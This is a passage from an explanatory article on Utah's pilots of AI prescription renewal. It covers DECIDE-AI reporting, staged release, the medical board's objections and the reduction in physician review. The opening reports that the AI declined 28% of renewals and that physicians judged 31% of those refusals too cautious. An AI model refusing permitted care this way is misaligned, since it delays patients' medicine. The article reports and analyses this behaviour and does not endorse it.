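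The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare patients unnecessary delays, but the safety record so far comes from the more cautious version. Its approvals provide the least evidence about the borderline cases that a tuned version would newly approve.

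### What DECIDE-AI would require

Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI that supports medical decisions. It lists what readers need to judge a small study but does not set a minimum sample size or a safety threshold. Reporting several of these items would resolve questions about Nolla's pilot.

| DECIDE-AI item | What it would tell readers about Nolla |
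|---|---|
| Type of algorithm, version, inputs and outputs | Whether the app uses a language model, and what it knows about each patient |
| How the study recruited patients and chose their number | Whether the first 100 resemble later users, and why stage one ends at 100 |
| Changes to the system during the study | How many patients used the current version |
| How often users departed from the AI's recommendation, and why | Which prescriptions the physicians corrected in stage one |
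| How the study defined and looked for serious errors, and what it found | Which harms a count of zero includes |

The guideline also covers human factors, such as the system's usability and how users' performance changes with experience. For Nolla, that should include the time physicians spend on each review. If approvals take two minutes at first and ten seconds a month later, a drop in objections may be due to physicians rushing their reviews.

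DECIDE-AI suits the first stage best, because a physician still makes the final decision. Once the AI prescribes by itself, evaluators also need to follow patients long enough to find delayed harms and report how many they lost contact with. Otherwise, a patient who stops using the app after a bad reaction may count as a success.

### The case for staged release, and the objections

Staged release limits how many people are exposed to a common error, because physicians will very probably discover it in the first 100 patients, while they can still correct each prescription. The state can also end an agreement at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its answers to the public that a pilot cannot advance if it misses a benchmark, however long it has run.

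Laboratory tests cannot fully replace this experience, because real patients take blurred photographs, misunderstand questions and leave things out. Waiting can also harm patients. Doctronic's proposal mentions shortages of primary care physicians in all but five of Utah's counties, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. A few hundred closely reviewed cases are a reasonable start for a mild condition and a cream that patients can stop using.

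In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot, which it had learned of only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, without which patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce declined the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that practising specialists had examined the plan beforehand.

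That reply answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but the board's concern about slow harm applies mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to those phases in particular because they would let an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It notes that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. An AI could follow its rules correctly in approving a renewal and still miss that chance, and a reviewer who checks only the prescription would record no error.

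In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also discussed whether the renewal pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Access would help both the AI and the reviewers, who could compare the patient's answers with the record. The state's slides for the medical board list stronger record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

The pilots also lack a comparison group. If the AI made one serious error in 500 renewals, the pilot wouldn't show whether physicians err more or less often. Randomly assigning some requests to ordinary care would help answer that, and would also show whether the AI gets patients their medicine sooner. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits from Doctronic's system, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

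There are few other safeguards to make up for these gaps. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician whom Sunil quotes, compares the renewal pilot to giving a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years under supervision.

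The weakest point of both plans is the drop from reviewing every case to reviewing about a tenth, which comes after too few patients to rule out rare errors. The state could make the change more gradual and review a larger share of cases where an undetected error would do more harm. It could also return to full review for each major software update, new medicine or new group of patients, such as 13-year-olds.
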